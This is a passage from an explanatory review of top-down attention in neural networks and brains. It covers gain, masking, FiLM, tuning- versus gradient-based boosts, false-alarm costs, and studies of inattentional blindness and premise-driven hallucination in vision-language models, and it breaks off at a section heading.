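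Cao and colleagues used the gates to locate objects in photographs, with the correct category as the goal. The error rate was 38.8%, against 44.6% for a similar method without feedback. The target object was always present, so this test couldn't measure false alarms.

The network also classified each photograph again after zooming in on the likely locations of its first five guesses. This lowered the error rate from 32.28% to 30.49% overall, and by almost 5 percentage points when the object filled less than a fifth of the image. The close-ups came from the full-resolution photograph, so the extra detail may account for much of this improvement.

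Masks can have much larger effects on simple images. In *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, Hu and Jacobs (2025) trained a second network to set the gates in one layer of a digit recogniser whose weights stayed fixed. On images of two digits side by side, a cue of "left" or "right" raised accuracy from 39.67% to 93.62%. Accuracy without the cue was low partly because a network that doesn't know which digit to identify can hardly do better than 50%.

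In another version, the cue specified a group of digits, 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and accuracy rose from 34.96% to 90.52%. But the second network needed the image as input as well as the cue. It had to determine which digit belonged to the group, so it did part of the recognition itself. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) extends gating to a wider range of tasks, including visual search and separating a figure from its background.

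### Scale and shift

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, combines a gain with an added amount. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, define it for a feature map F as

FiLM(F) = γ × F + β

where γ is the scale and β is the shift. A second network reads a question and produces both numbers for each feature map. As *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) points out, two numbers are enough to strengthen a whole map, weaken it, silence it or reverse its sign. Reversal can make the absence of a feature count as evidence, because a negative activity becomes positive.

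A negative shift sets a threshold that weak activity has to exceed. In the kitchen example, a scale of 3 and a shift of −2 turn the keys' activity of 2 into 4, just as a gain of 2 does. The results differ for a dull spoon that drives the shine unit to 1.6. With red halved to 3, a gain of 2 raises the spoon's activity to 3.2 and causes a false alarm, whereas the scale and shift raise it to only 2.8 and give a correct "no".

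Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple 3D shapes with questions about them, such as how many green objects are the same size as the green metal block. FiLM answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for the best earlier system without extra supervision and 92.6% for people. The question affected how the network processed the image through only 1,024 numbers, a scale and a shift for each of 128 feature maps in each of four blocks of layers.

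They also trained restricted versions, with these results on a separate set of questions:

| What the question could set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scale and shift | 97.4% |
| Scale only | 96.9% |
| Shift only | 95.9% |
| Shift, and a scale between 0 and 1 | 95.9% |
| Shift, and a scale above 0 | 96.3% |

Accuracy for the full version varied by about 0.4 points between training runs, so removing the shift may have made no difference. Limiting the scale to a mask lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, to no better than with the shift alone, which suggests that the ability to boost was useful. Still, every version scored above 95%, so a network trained with only one of these operations can evidently adapt to it.

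The full version relied mostly on scaling. After training, accuracy fell by 1.0 point when Perez and colleagues replaced the shifts with their averages, and by 65.4 points when they did the same to the scales. The scales ranged from −15 to 19, with many close to 0, so the network silenced many feature maps and strongly boosted a few. These changes are far larger than those attention makes to the firing of single neurons.

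Scales and shifts for different questions can also be combined. Perez and colleagues trained a network on images that contained no cyan cubes. They then took its scales and shifts for a question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. Using the resulting scales and shifts, the network could count cyan cubes. The method applied to only about a third of the test questions, but it raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%.

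Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen (2019), in *The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*, asked when such a signal helps at all. In their network, a cue such as "shoe" adjusted both the gain and the bias of each hidden unit:

activity = [(g + g꜀) × (Wx + b + b꜀)]₊

The terms g and b are the unit's ordinary gain and bias, and the cue supplies g꜀ and b꜀. The images showed one to four items of clothing, some of them blurred. The score was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a cue that raised both rates equally would not change the score.

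How much the cue helped depended on what the network had learned before it received any cues. On images with four items, the cue raised the score by 15.5 points if the network had trained only on single, sharp items, but by 2.3 points if it had trained on crowded and blurred images. On the most heavily blurred images, the gains were 21.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. Thorat and colleagues conclude that a cue helps only when the network can't already represent all the features it needs.

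### Weighting positions

Spatial weighting multiplies every feature map at position (i, j) by the same factor:

activity = aᵢⱼ × Fᵢⱼ

In Lindsay and Miller's version, the factor is 1 + k in the attended quarter of the image and 1 − k everywhere else, with k between 0 and 1. If the keys are on the left of the counter and the cup is on the right, factors of 2 and 0.5 again give 4 for the keys and 3 for the cup. A fork on the right would also get a factor of 0.5, even if it looked like a key. But this only works if the target's location is known in advance.

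Spatial weighting fails when the target and distractor are in the same place, as in two overlaid photographs, because it multiplies both by the same factor. If the target has a strength of 2 and the distractor a strength of 6, a factor of 2 raises them to 4 and 12, and the distractor is still three times as strong.

In the brain, spatial attention also shifts and shrinks receptive fields. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* found that gain improved performance in a neural network model, while receptive-field changes of the size expected in primates did not.

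A network can also use features to find the location. The module in *TDAM* (Jaiswal, Fernando and Tan, 2021) first masks the feature maps with a vector S, which has one number per map. It then adds up the masked maps at each position, weighted by S, and turns the total into a mask for that position. Places that contain the selected features therefore keep more of their activity. S comes from a higher layer's response to the same image, not from a chosen target, but a goal vector could replace it. FiLM has a similar effect indirectly, because regions with relevant features end up with the strongest activity.

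A spatial mask can be much finer than a quarter of the image. Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional Neural Network*, built a network that masks individual pixels to recognise handwritten digits on noisy backgrounds or overlaid on one another. It works in four steps:

1. The network turns the image into a set of features.
2. A goal vector that specifies one digit produces a mask between 0 and 1 for those features.
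3. The network reconstructs an image from the features that remain.
4. It keeps each pixel of the original image only where the reconstruction is bright enough, and a classifier identifies the result.

Given the wrong goal, the reconstruction could turn into the wanted digit even if that digit wasn't in the image. The last step guards against this by masking the original image, since masking can only remove ink.

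Wang and colleagues tried different digits as the goal and kept the guesses that the classifier confirmed. The system identified at least one digit in 95.46% of 5,000 overlaid pairs and both digits in 44.62%. This was possible because the overlaid digits cover the same area but mostly different pixels. In Lindsay and Miller's overlaid photographs, every pixel is an average of both pictures, so no pixel mask could separate them. Gains on feature maps still can.

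Removing ink can also create a digit, because an 8 contains most of a 3. In one example, a 1 laid over a 5 looked like an 8, and the system extracted a different digit for each of five goals. On noisy backgrounds, repeating the procedure raised the system's confidence in both right and wrong guesses.

### Look-alikes

Suppose the counter holds a fork and a red cup but no keys. The fork drives the shine unit to 2, and the gain doubles this to 4. The red cup's activity is halved to 3, so the network reports keys. A gain on the target feature only amplifies activity that is already there, but it does so even when the wrong object produced it.

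Changing the gains can't solve this. The fork and the keys both produce activities of 2 and 6, so any gain, mask or shift on these two feature maps gives the same answer for both. The network needs another feature that differs between them. If a third unit responds to a key's notched edge with an activity of 2 and to the fork with 0, the network can compare that unit with red instead. A gain of 2 on notched edges then gives 4 against red's 3 for the keys, and 0 against 3 for the fork.

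## Which units should be boosted, and at which layer?

VGG-16 has more than 4,000 feature maps in its 13 convolutional layers, and a goal signal can change the gain of any of them. Boosting the maps that respond most to a target, such as keys, works well in the last layers but poorly in the early ones, because a unit that responds strongly to keys doesn't necessarily make the network more likely to report them.

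### Boosting by tuning

Lindsay and Miller tested this rule on 20 categories, including padlock, paintbrush, toaster and seashore. They replaced VGG-16's final layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, and trained these on ordinary photographs. They then ran 35 photographs of each category through the network and averaged each feature map's activity over all its positions. A map's tuning value for a category is

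f = (mean activity for the category − mean activity for all categories) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is taken over all 700 photographs. If a map's activity averages 5 for padlocks and 4 overall, with a standard deviation of 2, its tuning value for padlocks is 0.5. In a search for padlocks at a strength k of 0.75, its gain of 1 + k × f is then about 1.38.

Without attention, the classifiers were right on 64.4% of images of two overlaid photographs and 55.6% of grids of four photographs. Guessing would give 50% on both. Attention at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, to about 83% and 78%. These are best-case figures, since Lindsay and Miller used whichever attention strength worked best for each category and layer. The benefit depends on which feature maps are boosted. Scaling all of them by the same factor didn't help, and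 reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse.

Attention helped less at earlier layers. Lindsay and Miller found a similar trend with a simpler target, a striped patch (a grating) at a particular angle, shown with a second grating at a different angle. Attention helped most at layer 10, where it added 14.4 points, even though the middle layers' maps were the most sharply tuned to orientation. Poor tuning in the early layers therefore can't fully explain why attention helped less there.

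Lindsay and Miller also tried applying attention at all 13 layers at once, at a tenth of the usual strength, and it did no better than attention at the best single layer. Reviewers objected that a tenth was not necessarily the best setting, so some other combination of layers might still help. In their published reply, they agreed that they had not explored the possibilities exhaustively.

### Tuning and gradient

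Tuning describes what a unit responds to. A unit's gradient describes how it affects the answer: it is the rate at which the network's score for a category changes as the unit's activity rises. The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose one early unit responds to thin metal edges and another to round holes, and a later layer computes a score for keys as 2 × holes − edges:

| Object | Edges | Holes | Score for keys |
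|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fork | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Napkin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edge unit's activity is 4 for keys and 2.5 on average, so its tuning to keys is positive and the tuning rule boosts it. But the later layer subtracts this unit's activity, because forks have even more edges than keys. A gain of 1.5 on the edge unit therefore lowers the keys' score from 2 to 0, the same as the cup's, while the same gain on the hole unit raises the keys' score from 2 to 5. The gradients are −1 for the edge unit and 2 for the hole unit, so a rule based on gradients would suppress the edge unit and boost the hole unit.

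Lindsay and Miller computed the gradients in VGG-16 using the same kind of backward calculation that Cao and colleagues used to set their gates, then averaged them over images and over each feature map. They compared each map's gradients with its tuning values across the 20 categories. The average correlation rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to about 0.5 in the last. Even in the last four layers, some maps that strongly preferred a category had a near-zero or negative gradient for that category.

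When gradients set the gains instead of tuning values, attention worked significantly better at layers 5 to 8 for overlaid photographs and at layers 5 to 9 for grids. For gratings, the advantage was significant only at layer 7. In the last layers, both rules reached the same peak.

The comparison slightly favours gradients because Lindsay and Miller calculated them from composite images like the test images, but calculated tuning values from single photographs. Part of the gradients' advantage in the middle layers could therefore come from information about clutter. But Lindsay and Miller also directly observed that boosts based on tuning fade as they pass through the network, which the difference in images wouldn't explain.

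### Why early boosts fade

They applied attention to an orientation at one layer and recorded the activity of later layers. At the layer where they applied it, feature maps that preferred the attended orientation responded more and the others responded less, consistent with the feature similarity gain model. This pattern weakened in later layers. Units that prefer vertical stripes at one layer don't mainly excite units that prefer vertical stripes at the next, so the boost spreads to units with various preferences. Boosting an early layer could even counteract a boost at a later one.

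Gradient-based changes showed the opposite trend, with little resemblance to feature similarity at the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied them but a clear feature similarity pattern by the final layer.

A boost to a location doesn't have this problem. Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, applied one to the pixels, before the first layer. Their network, CORnet-Z, has four convolutional layers modelled on V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. The network and seven people looked for an object in a grid of four pictures, sometimes with a cue to the quadrant where it might be. The cue multiplied people's d′ by 1.67.

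In the network, the gain was highest at the centre of the cued quadrant and fell off smoothly around it. A peak gain of 4 raised the network's AUC from 0.71 to 0.80, which matched the human improvement. AUC is the probability that a random image with the target gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a general bias towards answering yes doesn't change it.

The gain reached the last layer almost unchanged because when all of a unit's inputs are four times as large, its output is about four times as large too. Each layer also preserves location, so a boost to the left side of the counter stays on the left side, even though a boosted edge there may become evidence for a fork in later layers.

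### Gain without moving receptive fields

The gain also changed the network's receptive fields. If a receptive field lies partly inside the boosted area, the inputs on that side count for more, so its centre shifts towards the cue and its size changes. In the brain, such shifts occur together with gain, and several researchers have proposed that the shifts are what improves perception. Fox and colleagues could separate the two by rewiring the network to reproduce each side effect without the gain:

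| What changed in the network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 |
| Gain, with all its side effects | 0.80 |
| Position of receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Size of receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity within receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Gain only | 0.78 |

Gain alone produced nearly all the benefit. Fox and colleagues also measured how much gain reached each position in the last layer. Multiplying an unattended network's output by these amounts raised its AUC to 0.79. Dividing the attended network's output by them lowered its AUC to 0.72. This suggests that the choice of layer matters little when boosting a location.

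The gain helped by making the cued picture outweigh the other three. When Fox and colleagues restricted the classifiers to the part of the last layer that represents the cued quadrant, adding the gain did not improve performance further.

A gain of 4 is far larger than the 20% to 40% increases typical of single neurons. Fox and colleagues suggest that the brain amplifies small gains through normalization. When they raised each unit's activity to the power 3.8 and then normalized the layer, a gain of 1.1 grew to 1.37 after one layer. They left this step out of their main tests, so the result shows only that such amplification could explain the difference.

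They also tested only shifts about as large as those the gain produces, and only tasks that involve recognising categories. Larger shifts might help, and shifts might also help in tasks that require judging exactly where something is. For attention to objects, evidence from people supports narrower tuning rather than response gain. *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects by tuning sharpening* found that attention had less effect on brain responses when the target and distractor were more alike. A model in which attention narrows tuning predicted this, but a model with response gain did not. This tuning differs from the spatial tuning in Fox and colleagues' network, so both results can be right.

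### Does the brain boost by tuning or by usefulness?

In the brain, as in VGG-16, attention to features seems to work mainly at late stages. VGG-16's last five convolutional layers correspond best to V4 and the object-selective area LO, where attention has reliable effects. Lindsay and Miller point to an experiment in which people searched for objects in natural scenes. Those with stronger preparatory activity for the target category in object-selective cortex performed better, but those with stronger preparatory activity in V1 performed worse. A model of hearing with optimised gains also selects its target in its late stages.

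These results don't show which rule the brain follows, because tuning and gradients agree best in the late layers. Recording from a single area may not show it either. In VGG-16, gradient-based changes at an early layer looked like feature similarity by the end of the network, so a feature similarity pattern in V4 could come from a different rule in an earlier area.

Tuning leaves much of attention's effect on single neurons unexplained. Lindsay and Miller cite recordings in which the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the effect of attention on it was 0.52, so selectivity accounted for about 27% of the variation. Measurement noise must account for some of the rest.

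A proposed experiment could distinguish attention based on tuning from attention based on gradients. A monkey sees a cue that specifies an orientation, then two gratings, each with its own colour and orientation. In one task it reports whether the cued orientation is present, and in the other it reports the colour of the grating with that orientation. The cue is the same in both tasks, so tuning-based attention should change the same neurons in the same way. The gradients differ because detecting an orientation and naming a colour benefit from different changes in activity. In the network, the gradients for the two tasks had no positive correlation, so gradient-based attention should change the neurons in unrelated ways.

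Nobody appears to have reported running this experiment, and the closest evidence is older. Katzner et al. (2009) recorded from direction-selective neurons in area MT while monkeys attended to either the motion or the colour of a moving stimulus. Attention had very similar effects in both cases, although neurons tuned to direction should be of little use for judging colour. This counts against a rule based purely on usefulness. But attention to one property of an object tends to spread to its other properties, which could have produced the same result. In *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, two monkeys alternated between two orientation tasks with nearly identical stimuli. Their V1 activity gave little sign of which task they were doing, which also counts against a rule based on usefulness.

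Haimerl, Ruff and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted V1 comodulation supports task-adaptive sensory decisions*, found a signal in V1 that tracks how useful neurons are for the task. Monkeys had to detect when one of several gratings changed orientation. A neuron was informative if its responses to the two orientations clearly differed, so one that responded equally strongly to both was no use. About a quarter of the recorded units were informative in one monkey, and under a fifth in the other.

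In most blocks of trials, a single shared signal made the neurons' firing rise and fall together within fractions of a second, and affected the informative neurons most. Differences in firing rate could not explain this. Haimerl and colleagues suggest that the fluctuation labels the useful neurons for later areas, so that those areas can learn within a few trials which ones to rely on. This fluctuation is separate from attention's usual effect on average firing rates. The brain can evidently direct a signal at useful neurons, but this result doesn't show that it uses such a signal to set their gains.

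When a target and distractor are similar, the neurons that respond most strongly to the target are not always the best ones to boost. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Optimal attentional modulation of a neural population*, calculated which neurons to boost when searching for a target at 80 degrees next to a distractor at 100 degrees. Under one of the limits they placed on the gains, a neuron that prefers 45 degrees should get a larger gain than one that prefers 75. If tuning follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 75-degree neuron responds strongly to both stimuli, but only about twice as strongly to the target as to the distractor. The 45-degree neuron distinguishes them better because, although it responds weakly to both, its response to the target is about nine times as strong.

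Kozyrev and colleagues found a boost of this kind in area MT. In people, the position of the boost seems to depend on how fine the distinction is. Schulz, Bartsch and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel gain modulation mechanisms set the resolution of color selectivity*, recorded the magnetic fields of participants' brains while they judged whether two circles were the same colour. One circle was pure red or green, and the other was zero to four steps away from it, towards purple or turquoise.

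When the steps were large, the response after about 200 milliseconds was strongest for the pure colour in both mid-level and higher-level visual areas. When the steps were small, the higher-level areas responded most to a colour three steps away, about 2.4 times as strongly as to the pure colour, while the mid-level areas still responded slightly more strongly to the pure colour. Magnetic recordings give only an estimate of where activity arises, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed rule in which gain depends only on similarity to the target, because the gain would then peak at the target however small the steps were.

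### Does feedback need precise wiring?

Either rule seems to require feedback that reaches exactly the right units. Lindsay and Miller's reviewers asked how a decision area in the brain could have access to gradients. Lindsay and Miller replied that the area could learn the necessary connections by strengthening the feedback connection between a low-level neuron and a high-level one whenever the first helps make the second fire. They find it harder to see how a higher area could learn which low-level neurons share a given tuning.

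Another difficulty is that many neurons in prefrontal cortex, a likely source of the goal signal, respond to mixtures of features. Feedback from a neuron that responds to both red and vertical might boost vertical things during a search for red ones. Park and Serences (2025) argue in *Near-random connections support top-down feature-based attentional modulations in early sensory cortex* that random wiring largely solves this problem.

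Park and Serences simulated eight groups of 512 sensory neurons, with each group representing one location and each neuron preferring one angle. Above them were 1,024 control neurons, each with a 35% chance of an excitatory connection to any given sensory neuron. Every connection ran both ways, and inhibition balanced the excitation. They showed the network two stimuli at the same location, one with an angle of 90 degrees and the other 270. To direct attention to 90 degrees, they stimulated the 20% of control neurons that had responded most when the 90-degree stimulus appeared there alone.

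Those 205 or so control neurons responded strongly because, by chance, they had more connections than most to the sensory neurons that prefer 90 degrees at that location. Feedback returns through the same connections, so these sensory neurons receive more of it than average. A sensory neuron at another location has connections to about 72 of the 205, give or take 7. The inhibition cancels the average amount of feedback and leaves only small random differences.

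In the simulation, neurons that preferred the attended stimulus became more sensitive to it, and those that preferred the other stimulus became slightly less sensitive. At the seven empty locations, a decoder trained on responses to real stimuli performed at chance because the leftover differences didn't resemble a stimulus. They were still consistent enough that a second decoder, trained directly on them, could identify the attended stimulus.

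Completely random wiring doesn't reproduce the way attention to a feature spreads across the visual field in monkeys and people. Park and Serences reproduced this spread by making each control neuron slightly more likely to connect to neurons with similar preferences at every location. When a control neuron was roughly 1.2 times as likely to connect to its favoured angle as to the opposite one, a faint trace of the attended stimulus appeared at the empty locations. At a ratio of roughly 1.5, activity there resembled a real stimulus almost as closely as activity at the stimulated location did, so a brain wired this way might see things that weren't there.

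Feedback in the brain seems imprecise in some respects. *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity* reports that feedback related to a monkey's decision also reaches neurons that don't represent the relevant location.

Random wiring removes the need for precise connections, but something still has to activate the right control neurons. Park and Serences chose them by their responses to the wanted stimulus at a known location. They mention a theory in which the chemical messenger norepinephrine amplifies whichever neurons are already most active, but acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the goal makes the right neurons more active to begin with. Someone looking for lost keys also doesn't know where on the counter they are, and with fully random wiring, each possible location would need its own set of control neurons.

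## What does looking for one thing cost?

Someone looking for keys may mistake a fork for them, which is a false alarm, or overlook something unexpected, such as a burner left on. Luo and colleagues measured how a goal increases false alarms in a network. Psychologists use the term "inattentional blindness" for overlooking something unexpected, and a 2026 study looked for it in models that answer questions about images.

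### Training gains for one target

Lindsay and Miller calculated their gains from each feature map's tuning or gradient, whereas Luo and colleagues learned them through training. They inserted a layer of 512 gains, one per feature map, after the fourth block of VGG-16 and kept the network's own weights fixed. Every gain starts at 1 and can take any value from 0 upwards, so the layer can boost or silence a feature map but, unlike FiLM, can't reverse its sign. The network still chooses among all 1,000 categories.

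They trained a separate set of gains for each of 200 targets at five levels of attention intensity, written α. Attention intensity doesn't multiply the gains. It determines how much errors on target images count during training. Training multiplies the error on each target image by α and the error on every other image by (1 − α)/999. For one image from each category, the total is

loss = α × (error on the target image) + (1 − α) × (average error on the others)

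At an α of 0.001, errors on all categories count equally, so this setting serves as a comparison without selective attention. At 0.002, an error on a target image counts about twice as much as an error on another image. At 0.5 it counts 999 times as much, and at 0.999 almost a million times as much. At 1, only errors on target images count.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a photograph of a dalmatian in which many people can't make out anything until someone tells them there is a dog. Without a goal, the network's best guess was "shower curtain", at 5%. With the gains for dalmatians, it answered "dalmatian" at 55%. But gains that favoured "dalmatian" for any spotted image would also have produced that answer.

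### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

In the main experiments, half the test images contained the target, and the network's top answer counted as its report. Luo and colleagues used three kinds of image:

- ordinary photographs
- blends of two photographs, each at half strength
- natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, such as a dragonfly that another network confidently labelled a banana

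With all three, hits and false alarms both rose as attention intensity (α) increased, and the network became more biased towards answering with the target. Sensitivity (d′) rose until α reached 0.5, then fell.

The experiments locate this peak only roughly. Luo and colleagues tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5, although the relative weight of a target image grows from 2 to 999 over that range. The peak also depends on how responses are scored. In a 2020 preprint, Luo and colleagues counted the target as reported if it was among the network's top five answers. By that measure, d′ for natural adversarial images was highest at 0.999.

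They also compared the attention layer with retraining the network's last layer, a standard way of adapting a network to a new task. The last layer has 4,096,000 weights, 8,000 times as many as the attention layer. When both were trained with the same loss at an α of 0.5, the attention layer still achieved a higher d′ on all three kinds of image. Luo and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too late to change how the network represents an image, whereas gains in the middle affect every later layer. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the last layer had millions of weights and only about 1,200 training photographs of each target.

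In *The perceptual boost of visual attention is task-dependent in naturalistic settings*, Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained gains for sets of categories instead of single targets. Attention improved accuracy more when the categories were hard to recognise, and less when the set was larger or its members looked more alike. A follow-up with 2,000 tasks, *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021), found that difficulty was the property most closely associated with the benefit. These tasks used only images from the chosen set, so the results don't show how much attention lowers accuracy on everything else.

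### Why strong attention does harm

The loss formula explains much of the pattern. The loss on an image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. Suppose training can choose among three sets of gains for keys.

| Gains | p for keys | p for other objects | Loss at α = 0.001 | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.51** | 0.60 | 0.69 |
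| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.41** | 0.22 |
| Extreme | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.83 | **0.05** |

At an α of 0.5, training settles on moderate gains, because extreme gains cause too many errors on other objects. At 0.999, training produces a network that usually misidentifies other objects. At 1, the network can answer "keys" to every image without penalty.

The network's answer also depends on how strongly its other categories compete. If the gains silence the feature maps that identify forks, the network can answer "keys" even when the evidence for keys is weak. Luo and colleagues found that stronger attention silenced more feature maps completely. Silencing can also help, because many feature maps contribute only noise to a given search. Stronger attention also changed the pattern of gains, not just their size. The rank correlation between the gains at 0.002 and those at 0.5 was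 only 0.62.

Testing a network on an image without the target is in effect testing it with the wrong goal. If the counter holds only a cup, gains for keys might make the network label it "keys". They might also make it label the cup "bowl" by suppressing a feature map it needs to recognise cups. The false-alarm rate counts only the first kind of mistake, so it understates how much a wrong goal reduces accuracy.

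### When the target is rare

Hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common the target is, but the number of errors does. The rates below are invented to follow the pattern Luo and colleagues found. The last three columns give overall accuracy when 10%, 50% or 90% of images contain the target.

| Attention | Hits | False alarms | d′ | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | **93.2%** | 74.0% | 54.8% |
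| Moderate | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 92.1% | **88.5%** | 84.9% |
| Strong | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | 71.4% | 81.0% | **90.6%** |

Moderate attention adds 34 points to the hit rate and 5 points to the false-alarm rate. If a share b of images contains the target, this improves accuracy when

b × 34 > (1 − b) × 5

which is true when b is above about 13%. Going from moderate to strong attention adds 9 points of hits and 24 points of false alarms, which pays off only above about 73%.

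If 1% of images contain the target, 10,000 images include 100 targets. Moderate attention finds 84 of them instead of 50, but false alarms rise from 198 to 693. In this example, that is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Luo and colleagues likewise describe attention intensity as combining how much one expects the target with how important it is to detect it.

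Their loss formula has the same structure. It equals the average error over a stream of images in which a share α contains the target, so an α of 0.5 prepares the network for a stream in which half the images contain it. The test sets had the same proportion. For a target that appears once in a hundred images, 0.5 would be far too high unless a miss were a very serious error.

A separate threshold for reporting the target would avoid much of this problem. Raising that threshold until the network with moderate attention had 2% false alarms would still give it about 66% hits at a d′ of 2.5, compared with 50% without attention. The network in these experiments has no such threshold because it always gives the category with the highest score, so attention intensity has to set both its sensitivity and its bias.

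### Missing the unexpected

In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Expertise only partly prevents this. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules missed a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla, although many had looked straight at it.

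Inattentional blindness may be partly a failure to notice or report what the visual system has already registered. The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* describes an experiment in which most participants who said they hadn't noticed a red line could still accurately guess its colour and location. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, also describes evidence that people can be aware of an object without knowingly seeing it.

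### Do vision-language models miss unexpected objects?

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and gave them to four such models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked to count pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it about half the time. The models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

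Shin also checked images without an added object. No model reported one while counting ribs. With the open instruction, GPT-4o reported one in 36% of cases and the Claude models in at most 18%. Sensitivity ranged from 1.38 to 2.32, so the models could detect the objects and weren't just inclined to report something odd.

But a model asked to count ribs may leave out the star just because nobody asked about it. Shin replies that an instruction also makes people miss the gorilla. The comparison is incomplete, though, because people in the gorilla experiment were asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything, and many still said no, while the model was asked no such question. Even if it had been, the comparison would be imperfect, since a model can process the image again with the new question, whereas people have only their memory of the video.

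Shin's experiments with text also suggest that the task narrows what a model reports rather than what it perceives, and Shin reaches the same conclusion. They used written radiology cases that described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, so the models had no image to misperceive. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases, compared with nearly 100% when asked for all significant findings. On a smaller set of cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding under the narrow instructions, but Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it at least 83% of the time, and in one answer called it something it "can't ethically ignore". This difference probably reflects how the models learned to handle narrow instructions. The omission is still dangerous in a hospital, but it is weak evidence of top-down attention in vision.

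In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) estimated how a small change in an intermediate layer of such models would affect the final layer, and used this to find which words the intermediate activity most strongly favoured. The names of objects were already readable in the image encoder, the part that processes the picture before the model combines it with the question. The question then changed which concepts were most accessible in the decoder, the part that writes the answer. Replacing one concept with another in the decoder could redirect the answer, so the model was using this information.

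This selection counts as top-down attention, but it happens after encoding. In these models, the question can't affect whether the encoder detects a star, although it can make information about the star less accessible afterwards.

Human eye movements provide behavioural evidence too. The two models that Zhang tested predicted these movements better when the models and the people had the same goal, searching or free viewing, than when their goals differed. This was true even in scenes without the target, where the models couldn't predict eye movements just by locating it.

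Some apparent evidence of inattentional blindness in models has little to do with competing goals. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Huynh, Le-Khac and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect conspicuous items, such as one large circle among small ones. The models were asked about these items, so failing to find them is a limit on perception. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "inattentional blindness" for cases in which a model zooms in on the right part of an image but doesn't recognise the object it was looking for.

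### Objects that a question presupposes

A question can also lead a model to report something that isn't there. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, chose 258 photographs and paired an object in each with an absent look-alike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They then asked ten models four kinds of question:

| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
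| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is an absent object that doesn't look like the newspaper? | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | 43.5% |

To answer the last two questions correctly, a model had to reject the premise or at least avoid accepting it. Errors on the direct question about the magazine show that similarity alone causes some mistakes, but questions that presuppose the magazine cause many more. In the five models tested both with and without reasoning before answering, reasoning lowered accuracy on the presupposing questions about look-alikes from 60.9% to 40.2%.

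These errors resemble the false alarms of a network whose gains are set for keys, because in both cases a similar object is mistaken for the wanted one. Wang, Cui and colleagues found some evidence that attention changes. In 50 pairs of answers, attention from each word of the answer to the real object was 17% higher after a presupposing question than after a direct one. But any question about where something is would tend to increase attention to the most similar object.

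Most of the errors probably have another cause. More than two thirds of those in reasoning mode occurred on images where the same model had correctly rejected the look-alike when asked directly. One model stated in its reasoning that the image contained no license plate, considered which sign the user might have meant, and then answered that the plate was on the right. It had evidently not mistaken the sign for a plate. Models may also give text too much weight in general. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that ten models answered according to the text when it contradicted the image.

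People are susceptible to leading questions too. Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that people were more likely to say later that they had seen an object if an earlier question had presupposed it. Her participants were relying on memory, whereas the models still had the image.

The benchmark would also need questions that presuppose an object that is present, to distinguish a change in perception from a readiness to accept premises. Without them, a model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score on the presupposing questions, and d′ can't be calculated because there is no hit rate.

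## Can feedback learned for recognition be reused to search for a target?

Luo and colleagues trained a separate set of gains for each of their 200 targets. Konkle and Alvarez (2023) avoided this in *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*. They added feedback connections to a network, trained it only to name the object in ordinary photographs, and then used the same connections to make it search for a chosen category. This greatly improved its ability to find the category in composite images, and it seldom reported categories that weren't there. But the test images came from only ten easily distinguished categories, so the results don't show whether the network would confuse similar objects, such as a fork and keys.

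### One image, two passes

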